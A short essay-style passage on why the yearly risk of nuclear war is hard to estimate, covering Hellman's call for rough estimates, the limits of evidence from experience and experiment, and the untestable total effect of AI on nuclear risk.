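Hellman, a cryptographer, argues that even an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war that is within a factor of ten or a hundred would be useful. A risk of 1 in 100 million would be acceptable, he says, but at 1 per cent a year, a child born today would probably see a nuclear war in their lifetime. He is right that such an estimate would be useful, but it is hard to get. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 years without nuclear use. Dividing the path to war into steps helps to estimate the ones that engineers and experimenters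 can study, but the last step, a real leader's decision to fire, still has to be estimated by judgement.

A study can refute claims about things researchers can randomise, such as the briefing participants receive, the time they have to decide or the adviser they consult. The total effect of AI on nuclear risk is untestable, and no experiment can show what a particular president would do when a warning seems real.
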